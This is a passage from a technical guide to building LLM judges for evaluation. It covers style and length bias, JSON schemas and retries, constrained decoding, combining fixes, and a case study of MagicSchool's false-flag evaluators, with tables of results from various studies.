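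When code computes the overall verdict from the criterion scores, the verdict follows the rubric by construction, so schematic adherence is perfect. But if formatting has raised the correctness score, that error carries through to the verdict. The judge should therefore score content criteria on a version of the response without formatting, and only the call that judges presentation should see the original.

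### Telling the judge to ignore style

Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with two alternatives. One warned the judge about a specific bias, with wording such as "a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong". The other had the judge critique its first verdict for signs of that bias and then decide again. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for the ordinary prompt, the warning and the critique, in that order.

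| Bias tested | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Fake citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |

Warnings changed accuracy on length and formatting by at most 1.2 points, and accuracy fell in five of six cases. They helped considerably against fake citations. The critique improved every result in the table, most of all Gemma's accuracy on the length test.

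Some of these gains may be misleading. In the tests of formatting, tone and citations, the wrong answer was always the more polished one, so a judge that penalized polish would also have scored higher. A fair test needs an equal number of pairs in which the correct answer is the polished one. The critique also made the judge write out its reasoning, which the ordinary prompt had forbidden, and reasoning alone can weaken a style preference. In Soumik's experiment, step-by-step analysis lowered Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 68 points to 49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76 to 60. Naming the bias did matter on the length test, though, where Claude reached only 94.8% when the critique asked about bias in general.

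Ji and colleagues found that prompting judges to consider style could make them worse at recognising substance. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged ideas without background papers, such a prompt cut its style index from 0.487 to 0.257, but the share of pairs in which it scored the more substantial idea higher also fell, from 76% to 48%. For Qwen3.5-27B, both measures rose, the style index from 0.308 to 0.484 and recognition of substance from 51% to 76%. A team that adds such a prompt should therefore rerun both its style and substance probes.

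### Correcting the results afterwards

The remaining remedy leaves the outputs and the verdicts alone and estimates how much style contributed to them:

*log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (style of A − style of B)*

Style here means a measurable feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and *c* is how strongly it affects the outcome. Suppose B's quality is 0.3 higher, A is longer by one unit, and *c* is 0.5. The log-odds that A wins are −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so A wins 55% of the time. If the style difference is set to zero, the log-odds are −0.3 and A wins 43% of the time.

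This is the same kind of equation that corrects for answer order, but length is harder to isolate. A team can swap the order of two answers without affecting their quality, whereas longer answers often contain more content. The estimate of *c* therefore includes any real merit that accompanies length, and setting the length difference to zero removes that merit too. The method also needs each model's style to vary, because if every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the equation could not separate length from quality.

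The best-known versions date from 2024. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline, added a length-controlled win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes the method as fitting a logistic regression to the judge's choices, then calculating the win rate for a length difference of zero. According to *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the regression also has a term for each instruction's difficulty, and the effect of length levels off as the difference grows. Chatbot Arena added a similar correction for length and markdown to its rankings and called it style control.

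Such corrections have since become routine. Arena-Hard-v2 has one built in, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used it to recalculate scores from the same judgments. The French government's Compar:IA, another leaderboard based on human votes, applies style control by default.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested style correction on about 137,000 Compar:IA votes. Correcting for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.635 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 0.717 for the raw ranking. The correlation should have risen if style had been hiding the models' real abilities. Correcting for formatting alone gave 0.703, which is not significantly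 different from the raw figure. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

The choice of correction can also reverse a result. In Ayyagari's data, Claude Haiku preferred Gemini Flash-Lite to Gemini Flash when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length, but the regression put Flash ahead. As Ayyagari points out, the correction changes only totals and leaves individual verdicts as they were. It can therefore improve a leaderboard without helping a developer decide whether a particular report should pass.

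### When length and clarity are real merits

Most of these remedies assume that presentation shouldn't count, but people reward it too. In the Compar:IA votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after correction for length and the other features. Between two otherwise equal answers, that would raise the win rate from 50% to about 52.6%. Greater length raised the odds by 8.3%. Voters may have been swayed by appearances, or the answers may have been clearer and more complete. Models that used more formatting also tended to have higher ratings, which fits both explanations.

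*Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the analysis controlled for human scores of the same answers. In that data, the judges rewarded length about as much as people did, so correcting for length would have made their scores agree less with human scores.

This is a reason to be careful with the word "bias", but it doesn't justify every preference for style. Soumik's judges favored markdown far more than the human readers did. Agreement with people also isn't always the goal. A developer who wants to know whether the tests passed needs a judge that isn't swayed by bold headings, even if a hurried reader would be.

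A rubric can settle the question by stating which benefits of length and formatting the developer wants. For the billing report, that might mean:

| What the developer values | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The report names every file that the agent changed |
| An easy-to-find test result | The first two sentences give the test result |
| Brevity | The report has at most 150 words, not counting the list of failing tests |
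| Readable lists | If more than three tests failed, the report puts each on its own line |

A longer report can now earn credit for the file names it adds, but not for its length. A program can check the word limit, and the readability criteria can carry too little weight to outweigh a missing disclosure. If the team reruns the formatting probe, only the verdict on readable lists should be able to change. If the disclosure verdict also changes by more than the noise floor, style is still affecting the judgment of content.

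## Malformed output: schemas, retries and error states

A judge may assess a report correctly and still return a reply that the evaluation program cannot read a verdict from. Programs usually count such a reply as a fail or leave it out, and either choice can distort the results.

Most evaluation programs ask for JSON, a text format with named fields that software can parse. A reply can go wrong in several ways:

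| Defect | Example from the billing judge | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | A missing closing brace | Any JSON parser |
| Missing criterion | Verdicts on five of the six criteria | A check against the list of criteria |
| Label outside the allowed set | "Mostly pass" | A check against the list of labels |
| Reply cut off by the token limit | A long reason and no verdict | The stop signal that the provider sends with the reply |
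| Verdict that contradicts its reason | "The report never mentions the failing test. Verdict: pass" | A reader or a second model |

In an early round of judgments, Yorke found no readable verdict in 24 of 9,996 replies. Fourteen had hit the token limit, four contained hundreds of thousands of blank characters, and six were of normal length but had no label. One of Ayyagari's pilots had a 24% failure rate. Ayyagari had limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of internal reasoning, and thinks this made the model repeat itself until it hit the token limit.

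### How unreadable replies change a pass rate

Suppose 80 of 100 reports deserve a pass and the judge assesses all 100 correctly, but ten of its replies are unreadable. The table compares two cases. In the first, the unreadable replies are for eight good reports and two bad ones, the same mix as the whole set. In the second, they are for two good reports and eight bad ones, perhaps because failed sessions leave longer logs.

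| | Same mix as the whole set | Mostly bad reports |
|---|---|---|
| Readable passes | 72 | 78 |
| Readable fails | 18 | 12 |
| Pass rate if unreadable replies count as fails | 72% | 78% |
| Pass rate if the program drops them | 80% | 87% |
| Possible range | 72–82% | 78–88% |

Dropping the replies gives the right answer in the first case and overstates the pass rate by almost seven points in the second. Counting them as fails understates it in both. The team can't tell which case it is in from the pass rate alone, but it can report the range:

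*lowest pass rate = readable passes ÷ all reports*

*highest pass rate = (readable passes + unreadable replies) ÷ all reports*

In a study of safety judges by Weng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed JSON for 153 of 735 reworded prompts. The researchers calculated its flip rate once without those cases and once counting them all as flips. The two rates differ by about 19 percentage points.

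Refusals need to be counted separately from malformed output, because better formatting instructions would do nothing for them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had judges choose the more relevant of two medical passages. Of 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 583 returned a verdict, 249 were refusals and 168 were malformed. Counting the refusals as malformed would suggest a formatting failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the calls that the model didn't refuse. The malformed share was 32.7% with one version of the prompt and 12.2% with the other, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording was a parsing problem.

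Like false fails, unreadable replies add up across criteria. If each call independently has a 2% chance of returning an unreadable reply, about 10% of reports will lack at least one of five essential verdicts.

### From a schema to an error state

1. Write a fixed schema, which lists every field and the labels it may contain. In a shared call, each criterion should have its own required field, because a judge can skip or repeat entries in a free list.
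2. Restrict the judge's output to that schema, if the provider supports it.
3. Parse the reply. Check that it ended normally, that every criterion is present and that every label is allowed.
4. If a check fails, retry, but at most two or three times.
5. If the retries fail too, record an error with its cause.

For one criterion of the billing rubric, a valid reply might be:

```json
{
  "criterion": "admits_test_failure",
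  "reason": "The log shows one failing test. The report does not mention it.",
  "verdict": "fail"
}
```

Without enforcement, the parser must handle text around the JSON. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* tested judges on four output formats and found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON somewhere in the reply, but only a few returned only the JSON. Removing the surrounding text is harmless because it doesn't affect the verdict, but guessing a missing verdict can record a score the judge never gave. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, looks for a score in several formats and, as a last resort, takes the last whole number between 1 and 5. If a reply broke off after "the agent ran 3", that rule would give it a score of 3.

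Checking for missing fields is a separate step from parsing. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which evaluates simulated legal conversations, parsed the text between the first opening brace and the last closing one but did not check that all the fields were present. Valid JSON with one score missing would pass such a parser.

Retries work well for random defects. If 5% of replies are malformed and the attempts are independent, two retries leave about one in 8,000 replies malformed. Retries do little for a defect with a lasting cause, especially at temperature zero, where the judge may produce nearly the same text again. The retry should therefore change the request to address the defect, for example by raising the token limit after a truncated reply or including the parser's error message. Only a defect in form should trigger a retry. Also retrying verdicts that someone found surprising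 would push the results towards what the team expected.

Unlike an undecided verdict, an error means that there is no judgment yet, and it is resolved by calling the judge again or repairing the software. A fail on another essential criterion is still enough to block a release. Otherwise the report has to wait for the missing verdict. It also makes sense to stop the whole evaluation when errors become common. Ayyagari's program aborted a run if more than 1% of the replies were unreadable.

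None of these checks catches a verdict that contradicts its reason. One option is to show a second model the reason without the verdict, ask which verdict it supports, and send mismatches to a person. This tests only whether the two agree, so a wrong verdict with a plausible made-up reason will still pass. For simple criteria, code can prevent the contradiction by deriving the verdict from fields the judge fills in, such as whether a test failed and whether the report discloses the failure.

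### What constrained decoding guarantees

The usual way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding excludes the tokens that would break the schema at that point and scales up the rest:

*new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens*

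Suppose the judge has written its reason and reached the verdict field, where the schema allows pass, fail or undecided. For simplicity, assume each label is one token.

| Next token | Before exclusion | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| unclear | 50% | 0% |
| pass | 30% | 60% |
| fail | 15% | 30% |
| undecided | 5% | 10% |

At temperature zero, the judge now returns a pass, although its first choice was "unclear". Something similar could easily happen in practice. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only yes or no, it answered "UNCLEAR" in four calls. A yes-or-no schema would have turned those replies into ordinary verdicts and hidden the doubt. This is a good reason to include "undecided" in the schema and to explain in the prompt when to use it.

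Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a verdict but not its correctness. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark with three labels, notes that a model under constrained decoding always returns a valid label, so even guessing gives it an accuracy of about 33%. An unconstrained model can lose points for bad formatting even when its prediction is right. If a schema raises a judge's accuracy, part of the gain may come from lucky guesses that replaced unreadable replies. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), which measured form and content separately, all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

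Output can be malformed even with schema enforcement. A reply that reaches the token limit is still incomplete, and providers support only part of the schema language. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from long documents, no output was valid for a schema with 369 fields, though a rubric with six criteria needs a far smaller schema. Some tools don't actually enforce the schema but only tell the model to call a function with the right fields, and the model may not follow that instruction.

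For Ayyagari's judge, enforcing the schema cut unreadable replies from about 24% to almost none. The schema can't fully explain the drop, because a judge that repeats itself inside the reason field would still hit the output limit. Ayyagari suspects that constrained decoding also made the model less likely to repeat itself.

### Do format requirements make a model reason worse?

The dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024), which reported that models became less accurate when they had to produce structured output. Much of the later research attributed this to constrained decoding. Excluding tokens at each step can lead a model to produce text that would otherwise have had a low probability, so researchers developed decoding methods that stay closer to the model's original probabilities. Others disputed that the harm was general. Raspanti et al. (2025) found that constrained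 decoding can improve accuracy when a model translates sentences into logic, because it prevents malformed formulas.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models answered maths, science and logic problems in free text or in one of four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed a significant effect from the request alone. Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also lost none when JSON was enforced.

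*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about the cause. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The case against enforcement depends mostly on Llama-3.1-8B, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested agents that take customers' orders, enforcing a schema did not significantly change Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct orders (31.7% without it and 36.0% with it). The loss from enforcement seems to depend on the combination of model, task and software.

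Long formatting instructions in the prompt may reduce accuracy more than enforcing the format does. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of hard maths problems with free reasoning and 51% in its provider's JSON mode, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the prompt instead contained a 1,774-character schema, the model solved 34%.

These experiments tested problem solving, and none measured an LLM judge's accuracy with and without a schema. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) comes closest. In it, eight models approved or denied applications, some of which included an emotional story. The stories changed the outcomes by −0.5% with a JSON schema and −0.8% with free text, neither distinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring about bias but doesn't test accuracy. Judging a long log takes several steps of reasoning, like the maths problems, so a team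 using a small open model should run its labeled sample with and without the schema.

If the schema lowers accuracy, the judge can reason in free text first, and a second call can convert the result to JSON. Lee and colleagues found this significantly more accurate than a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. Letting the model think before its formatted reply helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. The second call needs only the judge's written assessment, not the log, so it should add little to the cost.

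### Reason first, verdict second

The order of the fields matters because a model writes them in sequence, so a written reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

Whether the judge gives its reasons before or after the score can change the score. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) had GPT-4 rate sets of flawed dialogues in JSON. The average score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, though the reasons were similar. It is unclear which order was more accurate, but the lower scores may have been, since the dialogues were chosen for problems such as repetition and contradictions.

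Leaving out the reason made judges less accurate in RubricEval. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges' preferences were with and without an explanation. Without one, most judges became less consistent on easy items. On hard items, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. These results support asking for a reason, but they are only indirect evidence about where to put it.

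Putting the reason first is still the sensible default, since it requires nothing extra. The order probably matters less for models that reason before they write the visible reply. Field order has no meaning in JSON, so the team should check a few raw replies to make sure the software has preserved the order.

### How recent benchmarks count unreadable replies

How to score an unreadable reply depends on which model produced it. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, marks refusals and unparseable answers as wrong so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad mathematics, likewise keeps missing and unreadable solutions in the total. In both benchmarks, the faulty output comes from the model under test.

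Counting a failed judge call or an unreadable reply as a failure penalises the tested model for an error it didn't make. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), which studies judges of computer programs, gave a score of 0 when a network error stopped a call to the judge, as if the judge had rejected the program. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also planned to count unreadable judgments as failures of the tested model, but all 72,620 judgments were readable, so the rule did not affect its results.

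Several studies exclude such replies instead. *SLMJury* does so and reports the parse-failure rate separately; most failures came from judges with fewer than a billion parameters. Rao and Callison-Burch exclude both abstentions and failed calls, so some of their comparisons cover different sets of items. Excluding an unreadable reply can also remove readable ones. Yorke's main experiment had only four unreadable replies in 17,000, but each removed a prompt from the comparison across all runs, leaving 496 of 500 prompts.

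Bellibatlu and colleagues count a malformed reply as a disagreement between the two wordings, because the judge did complete an answer. They leave out refusals but calculate how much these could change the agreement rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the medical passages, agreement could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%.

Abstentions differ from malformed output because they are readable answers. Chatrath and colleagues treat abstentions as verdicts, and calculate some scores only on runs that produced a report. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied when small open models decline to answer, and had a grader label such replies as not attempted. Some replies hit the token limit before it was clear whether the model would answer. Moon counted these truncated replies in several ways, and with each method, all 12 models scored worse than if they had never answered.

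## Using several fixes together

A judge with several failures may need several fixes, but a fix for one failure can make another worse.

### How fixes interfere

Each atomic criterion adds another chance to fail a correct answer, and how often that happens overall depends on the rule that combines the verdicts. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges grade security reports on invented cloud systems. They had planted the flaws in these systems, so they knew which reports were correct. A model-written rubric with about eight yes-or-no checks per system passed only 5.6% of the correct reports when every check had to pass. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, with the judge's answers unchanged. Many of the checks required things the task did not, such as advice on fixing the problem.

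The effect also appears with human labels. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people checked for unsupported claims, judges with no rubric passed 80.6% of the faithful answers and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. When an answer had to meet all ten of a list of checks, they passed 41.2% of the faithful answers and caught 95.0% of the unfaithful ones. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers.

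Evidence rules add to the strictness by turning definite verdicts into undecided ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) studies a fact-checker in which a program accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as evidence for that verdict. In a test where the evidence was easy to find, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. The judge had complete evidence for 33 of them, but it abstained on 15 and the program overturned its verdict on the other 18. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points.

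In one of these errors, the judge reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage, so it changed the verdict to "not enough information". The evidence rule stopped the "supported" verdict but did not recover the correct one, which was already in the judge's reasoning.

The direction of the push depends on which verdict needs evidence. When Kumar and colleagues required citations for complaints, the judge complained less.

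A schema can also shift verdicts, because it sets whether the reason or the verdict comes first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that when the verdict came first, judges correctly accepted more criteria but also wrongly accepted more.

For comparisons, the main side effect is that fewer pairs get a winner. An "Equal" option combined with written reflection made judges more consistent but left a stable winner in fewer than a third of pairs. Soumik also tested judging each pair in both answer orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, counting the result as a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels.

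| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combination | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

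On MT-Bench, where people sometimes called a tie, the combination helped three of the five judges. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie is an error, and reasoning alone beat the combination for all five. But fixes can also help each other. When Claude judged MT-Bench pairs in both orders, it produced ties on 32.8% of pairs without the other fixes and 12.5% with them, because the stronger prompt made its verdicts in the two orders match more often.

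### An order for adding them

The order below follows from which steps depend on which. A team should skip any step whose failure it has not measured.

1. Fix the output format, because unreadable replies distort every later measurement.
2. Give the judge the right material, correct the rubric, and let code check whatever it can.
3. Move essential criteria into separate calls if the judge misses conditions.
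4. Add an undecided verdict, so that the next step has somewhere to put a pass without evidence.
5. Require cited evidence if passes survive the removal of their evidence.
6. Judge both orders if the judge compares outputs, and separate style from substance if the style probe finds a preference.
7. Repeat judgments last. Voting multiplies the cost of everything before it and makes any remaining consistent error harder to notice.

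Starting with the format is usually safe. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, enforcing a schema lowered the share of correct orders by 1.7 points for gpt-oss-120b and 0.7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but neither drop was significant. The share rose for two smaller models.

After each step, the old and new versions of the judge should grade the same labeled items, with corrected verdicts and new errors counted separately for good and bad outputs. An overall score can hide a large shift in strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that detailed prompts lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points and that switching models changed it by up to 56.1, while accuracy rarely moved. After a switch to a new judge model, the noise floor, or how much verdicts vary between reruns, should also be measured again. In Ayyagari's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost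 never changed its verdict on reruns of Arena-Hard, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a flip rate of 5–10%.

When false fails rise, the judge's existing answers can show which criterion is responsible. Asgari and colleagues divide each failed output equally among the criteria that failed it:

*a criterion's share of a failed output = 1 ÷ number of criteria that failed it*

The criteria that fail an output split one point equally, which counts as credit if the output is bad and blame if it is good. If two criteria fail a bad report, each gets half a point of credit. If only one fails it, that criterion has a unique catch, and deleting it would let the report pass. A criterion with blame and no unique catch is a candidate for deletion. The team has to recalculate after each deletion, because two criteria may catch the same bad report, and deleting both would let it pass. A criterion with no credit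 may guard against a fault that the sample doesn't contain.

Retesting on the same items can also mislead. In one of the study's tests, a revised rubric changed no verdict on the 36 reports used to approve it, but on other systems it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%. Some labeled items should therefore stay unused until the end.

### Fixes for failures nobody measured

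*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested the effect of adding sensible-looking instructions just in case, using two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models extracted data as JSON, answered questions from supplied passages with citations, and followed formatting instructions, with 30 cases of each task. Simple programs checked the results. Commey compared a minimal prompt with four additions: a short wrapper about following instructions, generic rules after the task, a full "improved" system prompt, and guidance written not to conflict with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

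| Model and task | Minimal | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules that raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 cut its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. Under a paired test, that drop is too large to attribute to chance, regardless of which individual cases changed. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. Many of the cases came from templates, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of cases. The checks looked for citation marks and expected words but didn't test whether the source supported each claim. The study also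 tested prompts for doing tasks, not for judging them.

Asgari and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to review a judge's rubric for ambiguity and gaps, with no labels to show what was wrong. After four rounds with Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that a hand-written rubric passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The model had added its own requirements for a good report, including advice on repairs. It also deleted an open check for unmentioned weaknesses from a different rubric because the check was "too vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the judge caught fell from 100% to 25% or less. By contrast, a single revision based on 36 labeled reports had raised the pass rate of correct reports from 5.6% to over 80% without reducing what the judge caught.

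### Twenty-one evaluators at MagicSchool

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. It runs LLM judges, which it calls evaluators, on samples of the tools' output, and each evaluator looks for one type of failure. A fail verdict, or flag, goes to an analyst. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when most flags were false. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months of evaluations and did not confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to one judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the tools had not become worse.

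The team combined three remedies. First, it allowed most evaluators three to five runs per output, stopped at the first pass, and recorded a flag only if every run failed the output. Most outputs therefore still needed about one call. Second, it chose a judge model for each evaluator from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Third, it softened the rubrics. Depending on the evaluator, a fail now required an unambiguous violation, a fault that dominated the response, or a judgment on the whole response instead of single checklist items. For example, the rule against flattery had triggered on three phrases of praise. The new version required at least five, and the praise had to displace the teaching.

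Two synthetic test sets guided the changes. One had 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary model responses, to measure how often evaluators flagged. The other had 570 deliberately severe failures, to check that evaluators still flagged them. The table shows six of the 21 evaluators, each of which originally used a single run of Sonnet 4.5.

| Failure | Final judge and runs | Ordinary responses flagged | Severe failures caught |
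|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow answer | Sonnet 4.5, 5 | 54.71% → 0.12% | 96.5% → 100% |
| AI-style writing | Sonnet 4.5, 4 | 43.71% → 0.04% | 100% → 100% |
| Reading level too high | GPT-5.4, 1 | 11.28% → 0.00% | 100% → 100% |
| Student safety | Sonnet 4.5, 3 | 1.41% → 0.24% | 100% → 100% |
| Incomplete answer | GPT-5.4, 5 | 3.51% → 0.81% | 93.3% → 100% |
| Mathematical error | GPT-5.4, 5 | 0.32% → 0.40% | 73.3% → 100% |

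Across all 21, flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Confirmed false flags fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45, while confirmed real failures rose from 24 to 43. This raised precision, the share of flags that are real, from 0.6% to 49%. Every evaluator caught all the severe failures in its part of the second set.

The study doesn't separate the effects of the three remedies, but it contains some clues. Tripling the runs with the rubric unchanged cut flags by about 40% for three safety-related evaluators. The reading-level evaluator's flags fell to zero with a single run, so repetition played no part there. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes accounted for most of the reduction. The rubrics for the first two evaluators in the table produced about 61% of the original flags. Neither unanimity nor a softer rubric can explain why the judges caught more severe failures, so that improvement must come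 from the new judge models or from the stricter wording that the team added to nine evaluators.

### Why 1% is too many false flags

The 21 evaluators gave 21 × 2,482 = 52,122 verdicts on the ordinary responses. Suppose 43 of these concerned real failures, the number confirmed after the change. A suite that caught all 43 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce 521 false flags, for a precision of 43 ÷ (43 + 521), or 7.6%. To reach 50% precision, it could produce no more than 43 false flags. The final suite wrongly flagged about 0.09%.

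The 49% is also uneven. Two evaluators, for truncated and malformed responses, produced 30 of the 43 real finds and no false flags. The other 19 had 13 real finds among 58 flags, or 22%. (One table note in the study describes all 20 flags for incomplete answers as real, but the main text calls them false. Only the main text fits the total of 43.)

Precision may be lower in production, because MagicSchool designed the requests to provoke failures. If real failures were ten times rarer and the rate of false flags stayed the same, precision would be about 9%. That figure is a rough estimate, since easier requests might also cause fewer false flags.

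### What the severe failures leave untested

Catching every severe failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The team had dropped borderline cases and cases where people and LLM judges disagreed, so the set contained only failures that models recognise easily. The safety-related evaluators were also selected only if they caught all their severe cases. The smallest group had 12 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%. For the largest group, which had 79 cases, the lower limit is 95.4%.

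The unanimity rule does the most harm to the cases this set leaves out. If a judge recognises a moderate failure in 80% of independent runs, all five runs return a fail only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The rule still catches a blatant failure that the judge recognises on every run. MagicSchool kept split verdicts in a lower-priority list and has separate live moderation, so its analysts could accept these misses. The rule is unsuitable for the billing agent's release gate, where every missed violation becomes a false pass.

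The comparison has other weaknesses. The team used the same 2,482 responses to choose the settings and to report the results. It checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but read all the new ones by hand, so the rise in real finds may partly reflect the change in method. It also left out five evaluators that check whether responses follow instructions, which still flagged 2% to 21% of responses at their best settings.

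### Do better judgments give better results?

A judge's verdicts often serve a further purpose, such as training another model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the most accurate way of judging is also the most useful. Their standard protocol judged one criterion per call, with a written reason followed by true or false. They changed one part at a time and measured four things:

- accuracy: agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models
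- consistency: whether the written reason supports the verdict, according to another model
- repeatability: agreement between five identical calls
- robustness: whether the verdict stays the same under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions about evidence

They then used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models on medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model graded the results. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B.

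| Change | Quality of judgments | Results after training |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 | Less accurate in all four settings with GPT-OSS-20B; reasons less consistent in seven of eight | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict before reason | Most accurate of three formats in five of eight settings | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | Less accurate in seven of eight settings | Better in only 6 of 16 |

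Batching criteria generally hurt both judgments and training. Scores from 0 to 10 did not consistently improve judgments, yet they often gave better training results, especially with GPT-OSS-20B. This is probably because scores produced fewer ties: the training compared eight answers to each question, and a question provided no learning signal when all eight got the same reward. The mismatch between judgment quality and training results is uncertain, because the study gave partial credit to scores close to the reference but not to wrong true-or-false verdicts. Most differences in training results were also small.

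The good results from putting the verdict before the reason go against the usual advice to put the reason first. A reason written after the verdict naturally fits it, so the higher consistency is weak evidence for this order, but the training results are stronger evidence. For the billing judge, the extra wrong acceptances would be false passes, so putting the reason first remains the safer default there, although both orders are worth testing with a small judge model.

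The judges were also useful without training. Having them pick the best of four answers raised quality by 7.8 points on average, and having them pick from 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of revision based on a judge's feedback improved results in all eight settings. Using judges to choose between unfinished answers was less reliable and always lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on science questions. The judges and the final grader used the same rubrics, so these gains show better compliance with the rubrics, which may differ from what a reader would value.

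### The billing agent from start to finish

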